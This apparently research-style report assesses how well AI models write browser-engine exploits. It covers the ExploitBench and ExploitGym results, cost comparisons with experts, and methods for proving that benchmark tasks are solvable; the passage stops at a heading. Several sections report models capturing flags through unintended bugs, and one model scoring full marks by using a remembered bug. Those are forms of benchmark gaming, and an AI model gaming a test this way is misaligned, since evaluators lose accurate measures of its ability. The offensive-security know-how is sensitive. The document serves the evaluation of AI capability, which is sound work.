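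The work had two stages. In the first, the model had to produce an input that crashed the old build but not the fixed one. Mythos Preview produced 14 such crashes. The first took about 12 minutes, and each of the others took less than 40 minutes except the last, which took about three hours. In the second stage, the model started from a crash and had to read a secret file that ordinary JavaScript could not reach.

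The reported time for each bug is the fastest successful attempt at the first stage plus the fastest at the second. The 12 hours for all eight exploits is therefore the time for the slowest of the eight. It excludes the machine time spent on the other seven and on slower or failed attempts, so someone could match it only by running many attempts at once.

For the fixes in the study, Mozilla released the updated Firefox a median of 19 days after making the fix public. Mythos Preview could have written all eight exploits on the first day of that wait.

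Other models exploited far fewer of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 exploited two, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each. The gap was smaller for crashes, with 11 for Opus 4.8 and 14 for Mythos Preview.

Xiao and colleagues give a cost for a parallel experiment on 21 fixed bugs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, but not for the Firefox exploits. Working without source code, Mythos Preview produced eight kernel exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Writing a kernel exploit is a different job from writing an engine exploit, but the cost is of the same order as ExploitBench's $1,390.

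The Firefox experiment tested the engine alone, outside the browser, and reused software that Anthropic had developed in earlier work with Mozilla. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon. That may be true of running the model, but specialists built the system that gave the model feedback on whether it had succeeded.

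### Smaller engines and human help

Earlier models could write exploits for a simpler engine. In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a JavaScript engine with far less code than V8. The models wrote more than 40 exploits across six versions of the task with different defences and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six versions, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

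Most of the tasks took less than an hour, and a full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest took GPT-5.2 about three hours and $50. But all the exploits used the same bug, so Heelan's results are better evidence of how models handle different defences than of how many bugs they can exploit.

A few months later, a publicly available model still needed a lot of human help to exploit V8. The security company Hacktron described using Claude Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for the outdated copy of Chrome in the chat application Discord. The work took 22 sessions over about a week, and 27 approaches failed. Using the model cost $2,283, and the researcher spent about 20 hours helping it when it got stuck.

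The expert's twenty hours come to 2.5 working days, or $3,750 at $1,500 a day. Adding the cost of the model brings the total to about $6,000, which is within the $3,000 to $9,000 range for the first v8CTF exploit, which a person wrote. The two exploits are not equally difficult, but Hacktron's account doesn't clearly show that the model saved money, though it may have saved some of the expert's time.

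Calif's AI-assisted attack on Chrome took even more human work. Three people worked on it over three months, at between a quarter of full time and full time. That comes to 49 to 195 person-days, or about 10 to 39 for each of the five bugs the attack used. The time includes finding the bugs, attacking another part of Chrome and making the whole attack reliable.

Calif's project is better evidence that AI lets less experienced people do this work than that it makes experts faster. Without AI, the newcomer to browsers who found the V8 bugs would probably have needed months of study before starting.

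### What changes when the model has only a crash

ExploitBench and the Firefox experiment start from a fix, whereas ExploitGym normally gives the model a crash and a description of the bug.

| Test of Mythos Preview | Fix | Crash | Time or turn limit | V8 heap sandbox | Bugs exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, main condition | Yes | No | 300 turns | On | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Firefox experiment | Yes | No, the model made its own | None, but a limit on tokens | Does not apply | 8 of 18 (44%) |
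| ExploitGym, V8 tasks | No | Yes | 2 hours | Off | 38 of 185 (21%) |

These results don't establish that the fix doubles a model's chance of success, because the two benchmarks differ in other ways. Mythos Preview had three runs per bug on ExploitBench but only one on ExploitGym. ExploitGym's two-hour limit was also short for this model, which took an average of 1 hour 16 minutes to gain its first ability inside the heap sandbox on ExploitBench. The bugs differed too, since ExploitGym includes many fuzzer crashes. ExploitGym left the heap sandbox off, though, which made its tasks easier.

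The Firefox experiment gives a better idea of how much a crash helps someone who already has the fix. Mythos Preview produced its own crash in less than 40 minutes for 13 of the 18 bugs, so supplying one would have saved little time. For the four bugs it never crashed, a supplied crash would at least have let it try the second stage.

The value of the fix to someone who already has a crash is harder to estimate. A model can read V8's source code much faster than a person, so the fix may save it less time than it saves an expert. But without the fix, a model may be more likely to follow a wrong explanation of the bug until its budget runs out.

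ExploitBench's $1,390 should therefore be compared with the cost of an expert who also has the fix. For a typical V8 crash with the heap sandbox on, the estimate was ten days' work for an expert who already knows a way out of the sandbox. Having the fix removes the two days for triage and root cause, leaving eight days, or $12,000. The first v8CTF exploit may have cost as little as $3,000, but its bug had looked easy.

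By this comparison, Mythos Preview's exploits cost about one-eighth to one-half as much as an expert's. The advantage may be larger, because only the model's figure includes failures and because the model had to find its own escape from the heap sandbox. However, some of the bugs had public exploits that the model may have seen in training. Lee and Brumley saw it use general techniques rather than copy known exploits, but could not rule out copying.

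### How much expert work is left

A low price per success is less useful to someone who needs an exploit for one particular bug. If the model fails, that person has paid for the model and still has to pay the expert. The expected cost is

*M* + (1 − *p*) × *E*

where *M* is the cost of the model's attempts, *p* is its chance of success and *E* is the cost of an expert.

On ExploitBench, three runs with Mythos Preview cost about $610 per bug and succeeded on 44% of bugs. If an expert would cost $12,000 per bug and is needed only when the model fails, the expected cost is $610 plus 56% of $12,000, or about $7,300, a saving of 39%. Making the model free would increase the saving to only 44%, while raising its success rate to 90% at the same price would increase the saving to 85%.

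| Model's chance of success | Expected cost per bug | Saving compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10,210 | 15% |
| 44% | $7,300 | 39% |
| 70% | $4,210 | 65% |
| 90% | $1,810 | 85% |

This calculation assumes that the bugs the model can't exploit are no harder for an expert than the others. They are probably harder, and some may be impossible to exploit, which would make the saving smaller. However, a failed run can still save an expert time. Mythos Preview gained an ability inside the heap sandbox on 35 of the 41 bugs, so an expert could often continue from a partial exploit. If the expert took a day to check and understand that work, it could still save several days on many bugs.

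The strongest models probably now cut the expected expert time for a typical fresh V8 crash by about half, though anything from 25% to 80% is plausible. This estimate is a judgement based on Astra's 39% success rate on recent bugs, its likely gains from repeated attempts, and the lack of a fix. The saving is much larger on a bug that the model can exploit, because an expert may need only a few hours to check the result.

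### Who can use the strongest models

Most people can't use these models to write exploits. OpenAI ran its tests without the usual safeguards, and it says the public version of Astra won't create even a proof-of-concept exploit. Before the launch, OpenAI said it would open advanced security work first to a group of testers and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is widely available but blocks requests to write exploits, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers them instead. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Business customers outside the programme can still use it to scan their own code for vulnerabilities.

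An assessor without special access may therefore have to rely on a weaker model. In the Firefox experiment, Opus 4.8 exploited two of 18 bugs with its safeguards off. If it did equally well on V8 and its attempts cost $610 per bug, it would cut the expected cost of a $12,000 exploit by only about 6%.

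## How can an assessor show that a task is solvable without a reference exploit?

Wang and colleagues explain that ExploitGym lacks reference exploits for some tasks because exploits are so hard to write. An assessor without reference exploits can still show that many tasks are solvable, because one success by any model or person is enough. Showing that a task is impossible is much harder, and some bugs that seemed impossible to exploit have turned out to be exploitable.

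### Where ExploitGym's V8 tasks come from

The V8 tasks come from the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google's fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz, found some of the bugs, and people reported the others, including holes in the heap sandbox.

Google keeps ClusterFuzz's crashing inputs private, so for the bugs it found, Wang and colleagues used the test that V8's developers had added with each fix. For bugs that people reported, they used the file attached to the report. They collected 403 candidates, built the vulnerable version of V8 for each, checked that the input triggered the bug, and kept 185.

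This check shows that a bug is real, but not that anyone can exploit it. The inputs may make some bugs look less severe than they are, because a developer testing a fix only needs to show that the mistake is gone, not how much damage it could have done.

Some of ExploitGym's Linux tasks use bugs already known to be exploitable, because the tasks started as working exploits that researchers had submitted to kernelCTF, Google's programme for the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues cut each exploit down to a small program that only triggers the bug. An assessor could make V8 tasks from v8CTF entries in the same way. But there are few v8CTF entries, and the tasks would probably be easier than a typical set of fuzzer crashes because entrants choose bugs that look promising.

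### What the models solved

After the two-hour runs with the standard defences off, Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and reran each model only on the tasks it had solved. For V8, the defences were the heap sandbox and address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts memory at unpredictable addresses.

| Model | V8 tasks solved, defences off (of 185) | Solved again, defences on |
|---|---|---|
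| Claude Mythos Preview | 38 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | None to repeat |

Several models may have solved the same task, so adding up these columns could count some tasks more than once. The models solved between 38 and 87 different V8 tasks with the defences off, and between 17 and 20 with them on.

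A proof that a task is solvable therefore applies only to the settings used. Mythos Preview solved 38 tasks, but this does not show whether 21 of them can be solved with the defences on. Those 21 may well be solvable, because a sandbox escape that works on one version of V8 can often be combined with other bugs in that version. The models that escaped the heap sandbox used known techniques.

The models succeeded less often on ClusterFuzz's bugs than on human-reported ones, which tend to have higher severity ratings. More of the fuzzer's bugs may be impossible to exploit, or they may just be harder, and the results can't show which. If more are impossible, a benchmark made only from fresh fuzzer crashes would contain a larger share of impossible tasks than ExploitGym does.

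### How impossible tasks distort a score

If a model solves 30 out of 100 tasks, its score is 30%. But if only 40 of the tasks are solvable, the model has solved 75% of those. An assessor who doesn't know how many tasks are solvable can't tell which figure better describes the model.

Impossible tasks don't change which of two models scores higher, since both models fail them. They matter more when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold. If the developer plans to add safeguards once a model reaches 50%, but only 40 of 100 tasks have a solution, no model will trigger the safeguards. Scores that level off at 40% could also give the false impression that AI has stopped improving.

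Each new proof that a task is solvable reduces the uncertainty about a model's success rate on solvable tasks. If the model solves 30 of 100 tasks and those solves are the only proofs, the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. If other solvers raise the number of tasks proven solvable to 40, the rate can't be higher than 75%.

Wang and colleagues found that 239 of the 898 tasks in all of ExploitGym, which also covers ordinary programs and the Linux kernel, had been solved by at least one model. Mythos Preview solved 157 in two hours each. Its success rate on solvable tasks was therefore between 17%, its share of all the tasks, and 66%, its share of those with a known solution.

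It makes more sense for an assessor to keep the tasks without a proof than to discard them, and to report two scores, one for all tasks and one for the proven ones. Discarding the unproven tasks would leave only those that existing models can already solve, so the assessment could not measure what else a better model can do.

### How much pooling helps

Pooling results from several models helps because they don't all solve the same tasks. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. The five weaker models added only four that neither of these had solved. Together, the seven models solved 190 different tasks.

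The other 49 of the 239 came from giving Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 up to six hours per task. Mythos Preview probably accounted for most of the gain, because it was still solving new tasks well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. About a quarter of Mythos Preview's two-hour attempts had ended only because time ran out, so they provide little evidence about whether the tasks were possible.

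An assessor could try to estimate how many solvable tasks two models have both missed from the overlap between the tasks they solved. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many of the next catch are marked. If one model solves *a* tasks, another solves *b*, and both solve *c* of the same tasks, the estimated number of solvable tasks is *ab*/*c*. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and both solved 91 of the same tasks, which gives 157 × 120 / 91, or about 207.

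That estimate is too low, since the longer runs raised the known total to 239. The method assumes that one model's success on a task doesn't make the other's more likely. In practice, both models tend to solve the easy tasks and miss the hard ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Tasks beyond the 207th therefore aren't necessarily impossible.

Later models have probably solved more tasks. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, that would be about 355 solves, far above 239. But OpenAI may have used a more generous scoring rule. The same article gives ordinary GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95%, about twice the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues measured. Their figure rises to 23.4% if solves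 that used the wrong bug are counted, so a different scoring rule could explain most of the gap. More time or reasoning could also have contributed.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on ExploitGym than Claude Opus 5. The time limit still matters for recent models. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was strong with a two-hour budget but fell behind Mythos 5 at six hours. OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.6 models improved strongly on ExploitGym with more reasoning.

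A developer's overall score is of limited use for pooling, because the assessor needs to know which tasks the model solved. Two models that each score 30% might together show that anywhere from 30% to 60% of the tasks are solvable.

Repeated attempts by one model can also help show that a task is solvable. Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the ExploitBench bugs it exploited. A single attempt at such a bug would therefore fail about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues gave each model only one two-hour attempt per task, so they probably missed some tasks that the same models could have solved.

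### Six kinds of evidence

Pooled solves are one of six kinds of evidence that an assessor might use.

| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's own exploit | The task has a solution in this version of the engine | It takes days to write, and the expert may need more time than the model gets |
| An exploit that a bounty programme accepted | Someone exploited the bug on the programme's target | The task may use a different version or different defences |
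| Known use in attacks | Attackers had a working exploit | Outsiders usually can't inspect it, and it may have needed a second bug or a particular kind of device |
| Pooled solves by models or people | At least one solver succeeded under the task's own rules | Solvers may have used the wrong bug, and tasks beyond their ability stay unproven |
| A checked intermediate stage, such as addrof | The bug gives some real control over the engine | A defence may block the remaining stages |
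| Expert opinion alone | An experienced person considers an exploit likely or unlikely | The expert may be wrong, and nobody can check without doing the work |

The first four ways all depend on somebody having written an exploit. For a fresh crash, pooled solves are the easiest to get because an assessor can run several models on it right away, whereas a bounty entry or an attack depends on luck.

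An assessor may know that attackers have exploited a bug and still not have a working exploit. Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* mentions one such bug in V8, CVE-2026-3910, which neither the researcher nor Claude Opus could work out how to exploit. If this bug were a benchmark task, the assessor could reasonably believe it was solvable, but would have no exploit to run against the exact version and settings in the test.

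Reaching an intermediate stage is weaker evidence than a full exploit, but software can check it, as ExploitBench does for addrof and fakeobj. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the heap sandbox is on. When it is off, the remaining work mostly reuses old code, so an assessor who has both addrof and fakeobj can be fairly confident that the task is solvable.

With the heap sandbox on, the later stages are much less certain to be solvable. On 17 of ExploitBench's bugs, Mythos Preview gained an ability inside the sandbox but never reached code execution. Code execution may have been impossible on those bugs, or the model may not have been good enough. The model also got outside the sandbox on three of the 17, which makes those three better candidates for solvable tasks.

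In Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, a model can demonstrate each ability in a separate submission, and it keeps the credit even if later submissions lose that ability. An assessor who uses these results as proof should therefore check that a single program can do everything the next stage requires.

If nobody has got further than addrof, the assessor can make addrof the goal of the task. The test is then less informative about full exploits, but a failure clearly counts against the model.

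### When experts are wrong

When nobody has worked on a crash, expert opinion is often the only evidence of whether it can be exploited, but that opinion can be wrong. In several published cases, experts gave up on something that later worked, or the bug's symptoms would have given them good reason to give up.

The debug-build crash that GPT-5.4 exploited shows that a bug's symptoms can be misleading. ClusterFuzz reported the bug in October 2025. The reported input did no damage to the release build, so an expert with hundreds of crashes to sort could reasonably have discarded it. GPT-5.4 found another way to trigger the bug that read memory it shouldn't have, and used that to reach code execution with the defences off. The case is evidence against relying on symptoms, but not against expert judgement, because Wang and colleagues don't report what any expert thought of the bug beforehand.

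Attackers exploited CVE-2024-0519, a V8 bug with no public report and no public program that triggered it. Security researchers tried to reproduce the bug for a year without success, according to a statement by Lee quoted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026). Mythos Preview reproduced it. An assessor who relied on the researchers' failed attempts would have rejected the task as unsolvable, even though attackers had already exploited the bug.

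However, a researcher writing on Sidechannels took up the bug in late 2025 and published an analysis of its cause, so people could make some progress on it. It was one of seven V8 bugs from 2024 that attackers had used and for which the researcher could find no public explanation. A bug may go a long time without a public solution partly because few people have tried to solve it, or because those who succeeded did not publish.

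In a third case, two experts misjudged a method for exploiting CVE-2023-6702. Publicly known exploits for the bug worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that Lee had discussed a different approach with the person who wrote an earlier v8CTF exploit for it, and that they "quickly dismissed" the approach because of its complexity. Mythos Preview used that approach to produce an exploit that worked nearly every time. Both experts already knew that the bug was exploitable, so their mistake was about whether the approach was practical. But an expert who makes that mistake about every approach will call a solvable task impossible.

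These people were experienced. Lee has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, gives CVE-2024-7965 as another example. Mythos Preview wrote the first exploit for it on x86-64, the processor type in most desktop computers, after the people who reported the bug had failed to. An expert's answer about whether this bug was exploitable could have depended on the processor, so an assessor should ask experts about the exact machine and version in the task.

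Model results can also be misleading. Hacktron's researcher knew how to exploit another V8 bug, CVE-2025-12429, but Claude Opus couldn't work out how. An assessor who relied only on that model's results would have left the bug on the unproven list.

None of this shows how often experts are wrong. Lee and Brumley chose their cases because the model had done better than people expected, and Bugcrowd benefits from striking results because it helped launch the benchmark. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reports that Brumley also cautioned against assuming the results would apply to other software, such as web applications.

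Published examples will also mostly show experts being too pessimistic about exploitability, even if they are too optimistic just as often. A single exploit disproves an expert's claim that a bug is unexploitable, but if nobody manages to exploit a bug that an expert called exploitable, the expert can always say that the solvers weren't good enough.

An assessor could measure part of the error in expert judgment by asking experts, before any model starts, which crashes they think are exploitable and how confident they are. If models later exploited 20 of 100 bugs that experts had called unexploitable, at least 20% of those predictions were wrong. Until someone does this, expert opinion is more useful for choosing which crashes to try first than for ruling out tasks as impossible.

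### When the solver uses a different bug

A model can run code on the target without exploiting the bug it was given. This happened often in ExploitGym, where a model must read a secret flag to succeed. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended bug. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 120 of them through the intended bug.

Usually, the model found a more powerful flaw near the one it was analyzing and switched to it. In rarer cases, it classified the supplied bug as unexploitable and searched for a new one, sometimes by writing its own fuzzer.

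A solve that doesn't use the supplied bug proves the task solvable if any flag earns full credit, but not if the model must use that bug. Requiring the supplied bug is the right rule for an assessor who wants to know whether a particular crash is dangerous. But a model that gets the flag another way has shown an ability that the assessor will probably want to record as well.

Wang and colleagues had AI models judge which bug each exploit used. They tested these judges on 58 successful attempts that human experts had also labelled, 28 of which used an unrelated bug. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the experts' labels every time. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit for an unrelated bug.

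Only the Claude judge checked Mythos Preview's results. If it accepts 2 in 28 unrelated exploits, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes used the wrong bug. These errors barely change the score, but they matter more for showing that tasks are solvable, because each one could cause an impossible task to be counted as proven solvable.

An assessor can also check the exploit by running it on a version of the engine with the fix. If it still works, it probably used a different bug. Lee and Brumley confirm crashes this way, by comparing V8 builds from just before and just after the fix. For code execution, however, ExploitBench gives credit for what happens on the vulnerable build, which is how GPT-6 Astra could get full marks on a task by exploiting a bug it remembered.

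Comparing the vulnerable and fixed builds can mislead in both directions. If the fix is incomplete, the exploit may still work through the original bug. In *CyberGym* (2025), an earlier benchmark that asked models to reproduce known bugs, some of the models' inputs still crashed the fixed versions. These crashes involved 17 inadequate fixes and 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities. An exploit for an unrelated bug may also stop working on the fixed build because of a small change in how memory is arranged. When the two builds give a surprising result, someone has to examine the exploit.

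Old versions of V8 make this problem worse because they contain many bugs that have since become public. If the task uses a crash in the newest version, a model has fewer known bugs to use instead, although it can still find a new one.

### Why a missing solution can be useful

A model can't have learned a solution from its training data if nobody has published one, which is an advantage of lacking reference exploits. Wang and colleagues point this out about ExploitGym, and their judges also reject attempts that simply reproduce a known public exploit.

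The more public a proof of solvability is, the more likely a model is to have seen it. A published v8CTF exploit proves that the bug can be exploited, but a model that later succeeds on the same bug may be remembering part of the answer. Astra scored much lower on recent bugs than on ExploitBench's older ones, which is consistent with such recall. However, The Decoder notes that some ExploitBench bugs have no public exploit or bug report.

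Even if the solution is secret, a model's training data may reveal the cause of the bug, because the fixes for ExploitGym's V8 bugs and their tests are in V8's public source code. To avoid this, the assessor needs crashes that became public only after the model's training data ends.

Pooling can also leak solutions. Lee and Brumley have published the full transcripts of the public models' runs, which lets other researchers check them. One of those runs ended in a complete exploit, which later models could learn from. An assessor who wants to keep using a task can publish only the fact that someone solved it, and have a second assessor run the exploit privately to confirm that it works.

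## What would it cost to check a whole set of tasks?

Paying experts to write reference exploits for 30 crash-derived tasks would cost roughly $1.9 million, most of it spent on crashes that nobody manages to exploit. Letting an AI model try first could reduce the cost to a little over $110,000. But that method only checks tasks that a current model can already solve, so an assessor who wants to measure stronger models still has to pay experts for harder tasks.

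### The cost of one validated task

A task is validated once someone has written a reference exploit for it. Suppose an assessor gives experts one crash after another and tells them to abandon any crash they haven't exploited after *c* days. Let *p* be the share of crashes they exploit before that cutoff, *t* the average number of days a success takes, and *w* the price of an expert-day.

If experts exploit three crashes in ten, the assessor needs 3.3 crashes on average to get one success. The success takes *t* days, and each of the other 2.3 crashes uses up the full *c* days. In general there are (1 − *p*)/*p* failures for each success, so the expected cost of one validated task is

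*w* × (*t* + *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

If *p* is 30%, *t* is eight days, *c* is 15 days and *w* is $1,500, the day rate assumed for bounty work, each validated task takes 43 expert-days and costs $64,500. The success takes eight of those days and the failures take 35. Thirty validated tasks would require 100 crashes and 1,290 expert-days, and would cost about $1.9 million. One person would need almost six years to do the work.

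The 70 failures still have some use, because the assessor can keep those crashes in the set as unproven tasks. They are also censored attempts, meaning that work stopped after a known time without producing an exploit. Published accounts of exploit writing leave out such attempts.

### Which input matters most

The table varies one input at a time. The values for *t* stop at 15 days because no successful attempt can take longer than the cutoff.

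| Input | Values tried | Expert-days per validated task | Cost per validated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share exploited (*p*) | 50% to 15% | 23 to 93 | $34,500 to $139,500 |
| Days per success (*t*) | 3 to 15 | 38 to 50 | $57,000 to $75,000 |
| Day rate (*w*) | $1,000 to $3,000 | 43 | $43,000 to $129,000 |

The share of crashes exploited affects the cost most, but it has the weakest evidence of any input. People in the field gave Ablon and Bogart estimates from 0.5% to 50% for the share of crashes that become useful vulnerabilities. The share that an expert can exploit within 15 days must be lower. If that share were 1%, one validated task would cost $2.2 million, which would make this approach impractical for any assessor.

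The time per success, which exploit authors report, hardly affects the total. Cutting it from eight days to three saves $7,500 per task. Thirty tasks cost about $540,000 if all three inputs are at the favourable end of the table, and $9 million if all three are at the unfavourable end.

An assessor can save much more by spending less time on failures. The formula counts 15 days for every failure, but an expert will often see within a day or two that a crash looks unexploitable. If experts drop half of the failures after two days, the average failure takes 8.5 days and the cost per validated task falls to about $41,750. If the average failure takes three days, the cost is $22,500.

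Some quickly rejected crashes will be exploitable, like the debug-build crash that GPT-5.4 exploited. These mistakes lower *p* and remove the tasks that would be hardest for a model.

### When to give up

A longer cutoff lets experts finish more exploits, but it also makes every failure more expensive. The best cutoff depends on how exploit times are distributed, so the assessor has to assume a distribution. Suppose 37.5% of crashes are exploitable, and the times to exploit them follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow cases. Suppose the median is eight days and four in five take between three and 20 days, the range estimated earlier for a V8 crash with the heap sandbox off.

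| Cutoff | Share of crashes exploited | Average days per success | Expert-days per validated task | Crashes needed for 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10% | 3.4 | 49 | 305 |
| 10 days | 23% | 5.6 | 39 | 129 |
| 15 days | 30% | 7.1 | 42 | 100 |
| 20 days | 33% | 8.1 | 48 | 90 |
| 30 days | 36% | 9.3 | 62 | 83 |

Ten days is the cheapest cutoff in the table, but 15 days costs only about 8% more. Fifteen days is probably the better choice, because the extra exploits are for harder bugs and the assessor needs fewer crashes. Thirty days is hard to justify unless the assessor wants very hard tasks.

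A single cutoff for all crashes is unnecessarily crude. An expert who has fakeobj on day 15 is probably close to finishing and should carry on, while one who still can't explain the crash on day seven might reasonably stop. The assessor could review each attempt every five days and pay for more time only if there has been progress.

### What assessors have paid experts

Several groups have paid security experts to attempt test tasks so they could compare people with AI models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, pays people $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's advert *Contractor Software Engineers* offers the top of that range, and possibly more for very skilled people.

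METR offered a bounty of $300 for building a new task, multiplied by the number of hours a professional would need to complete it. It has since paused that programme.

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals a flat $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for ways into a university's computer network. The same Stanford group offers $2,000 for about ten hours of work in Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a call for participants in a study of how expert hackers solve problems.

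The closest match to exploit writing is *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a 2026 advert in which Lyptus Research sought people to do timed attack tasks, including some on memory-safety bugs. The Decoder reports that ten experts took part in the resulting study.

| Who paid | For what | Pay for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Attempting tasks | $400–$800, or up to $2,000 with bonuses |
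| METR | Building tasks | $2,400 per eight hours of task length |
| Lin and colleagues | Testing a network | Up to $1,600 |
| Trinity | Solving security tasks | About $1,600 |
| Lyptus Research | Attempting attack tasks | Up to $800 |

The assumed $1,500 a day is therefore towards the top of the range that assessors have paid. But the jobs they paid for lasted hours, and none was restricted to browser specialists. Someone who can exploit V8 has other ways to earn money and may want more than $1,500 a day for weeks of work that could well fail.

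METR also had far fewer failures to pay for. Tadepalli reports that 61% of attempts succeeded on HCAST, METR's main set of tasks. That is 0.64 failures per success, compared with 2.3 in the example budget for crashes. HCAST's designers wrote the tasks to be solved, and failures were also cheap because most attempts stopped at eight hours. Even so, people solved only 110 of the 189 tasks.

The way an assessor pays people can distort the results. The METR contractors earned one bonus for succeeding and another for being the fastest. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, they could drop tasks that weren't going well, and had an incentive to. Dropping those tasks makes hard tasks look quicker than they are.

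Nobody at METR completed the contributor's own task, so METR's estimate of its length relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the number of hours was higher. The contributor says both were honest, but notes that METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one.

A fixed fee for each successful engine exploit would also lead experts to choose the most promising crashes and ignore the rest, as bounty hunters do. Paying by the day, assigning crashes at random and asking for a simple time log would avoid this and let the assessor measure *p*.

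A METR researcher says in a comment on the contributor's post that METR had spent more than $150,000 on these human attempts, on top of bounties and infrastructure. The example budget for 30 engine tasks is over 12 times that amount. The researcher adds that good tasks are so expensive that METR made only as many as it needed to keep the margin of error acceptable.

Anyone assessing exploit writing would face the same trade-off. If a model solves half of 30 tasks, the 95% margin of error on its score is about 18 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 120 tasks, which would cost $7.7 million at the example price.

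### Trying AI first

Suppose the assessor instead runs a model on every crash, for $600 each, and the model exploits one crash in five. Each success then costs $3,000 in model fees. An expert spends another half a day, at a cost of $750, checking that the exploit works and uses the right bug. This brings the cost of one validated task to $3,750, about a seventeenth of the expert-only price. Thirty tasks would cost $112,500 and require 150 crashes.

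The $600 is roughly the price of three runs with Claude Mythos Preview in the benchmark by Lee and Brumley. The one-in-five success rate is the same model's result on the V8 tasks of Wang and colleagues. The two tests had different rules, so combining their figures gives only a rough estimate. A newer model should succeed more often. At a 40% success rate and the same price per crash, a validated task would cost $2,250.

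Prices for other kinds of work suggest that $3,000 per success is a cautious allowance. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a general test of long computer tasks, the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model. An assessor could run a cheap model on every crash and use an expensive one only on the crashes it fails to solve.

The half-day of checking covers only the valid exploits. Mythos Preview captured about three in ten of its ExploitGym flags through the wrong bug, so an expert would have to check about 1.4 exploits for each valid one, which raises the price per task to about $4,080. AI judges can do some of this work. Wang and colleagues had two AI judges score 313 solves, and the judges agreed on 294, so people had to settle only 19.

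### Paying for harder tasks

But this method selects tasks by whether a current model can solve them. If the assessor keeps only the validated tasks, the model that checked them has already solved the whole set. A better model may solve them more reliably, but its score can't measure how far its ability extends beyond them.

Such a set would go out of date quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes hard exploit-development tasks on which the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench within months of the benchmark's publication.

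Other assessors also have few measured human times for the longest tasks, where they need them most. Tadepalli counts 31 tasks in METR's current set that should take a person eight hours or more, and only five have a measured time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the institute had only six cyber tasks that long. A typical engine exploit, at eight expert-days, would take 64 hours.

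Running the model first and paying experts to work only on the crashes it fails to exploit saves little. In the expert-only budget, experts could exploit 30 of the 100 crashes within 15 days. Suppose the model exploits 20 of those 30, and the ten it misses take an expert ten days each.

| Approach to the same 100 crashes | Tasks validated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 30 | $1,935,000 |
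| AI only, with expert checks | 20 | $75,000 |
| AI first, then experts on the other 80 | 30 | $1,800,000 |

The experts still spend 15 days on each of the 70 crashes that nobody exploits, which accounts for most of the cost. The ten extra tasks cost $172,500 each. The model does two-thirds of the successful work but reduces the total cost by 7%.

A better plan is to give experts only the crashes on which a model made progress but didn't finish. Mythos Preview left 17 such bugs on ExploitBench. If experts can finish half of these cases, spending five days on each success and stopping work on the others after ten, each validated task takes 15 expert-days and costs $22,500. Ten of them would cost $225,000, and including the 20 tasks that the model solved would bring the total to $300,000.

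Choosing tasks the model half-finished creates a milder form of the same selection problem, since the next model will probably solve those first. An assessor who wants the set to stay useful should also spend some money on crashes where the model made no progress, though each of these may cost well over $100,000.

### Stopping at addrof and fakeobj

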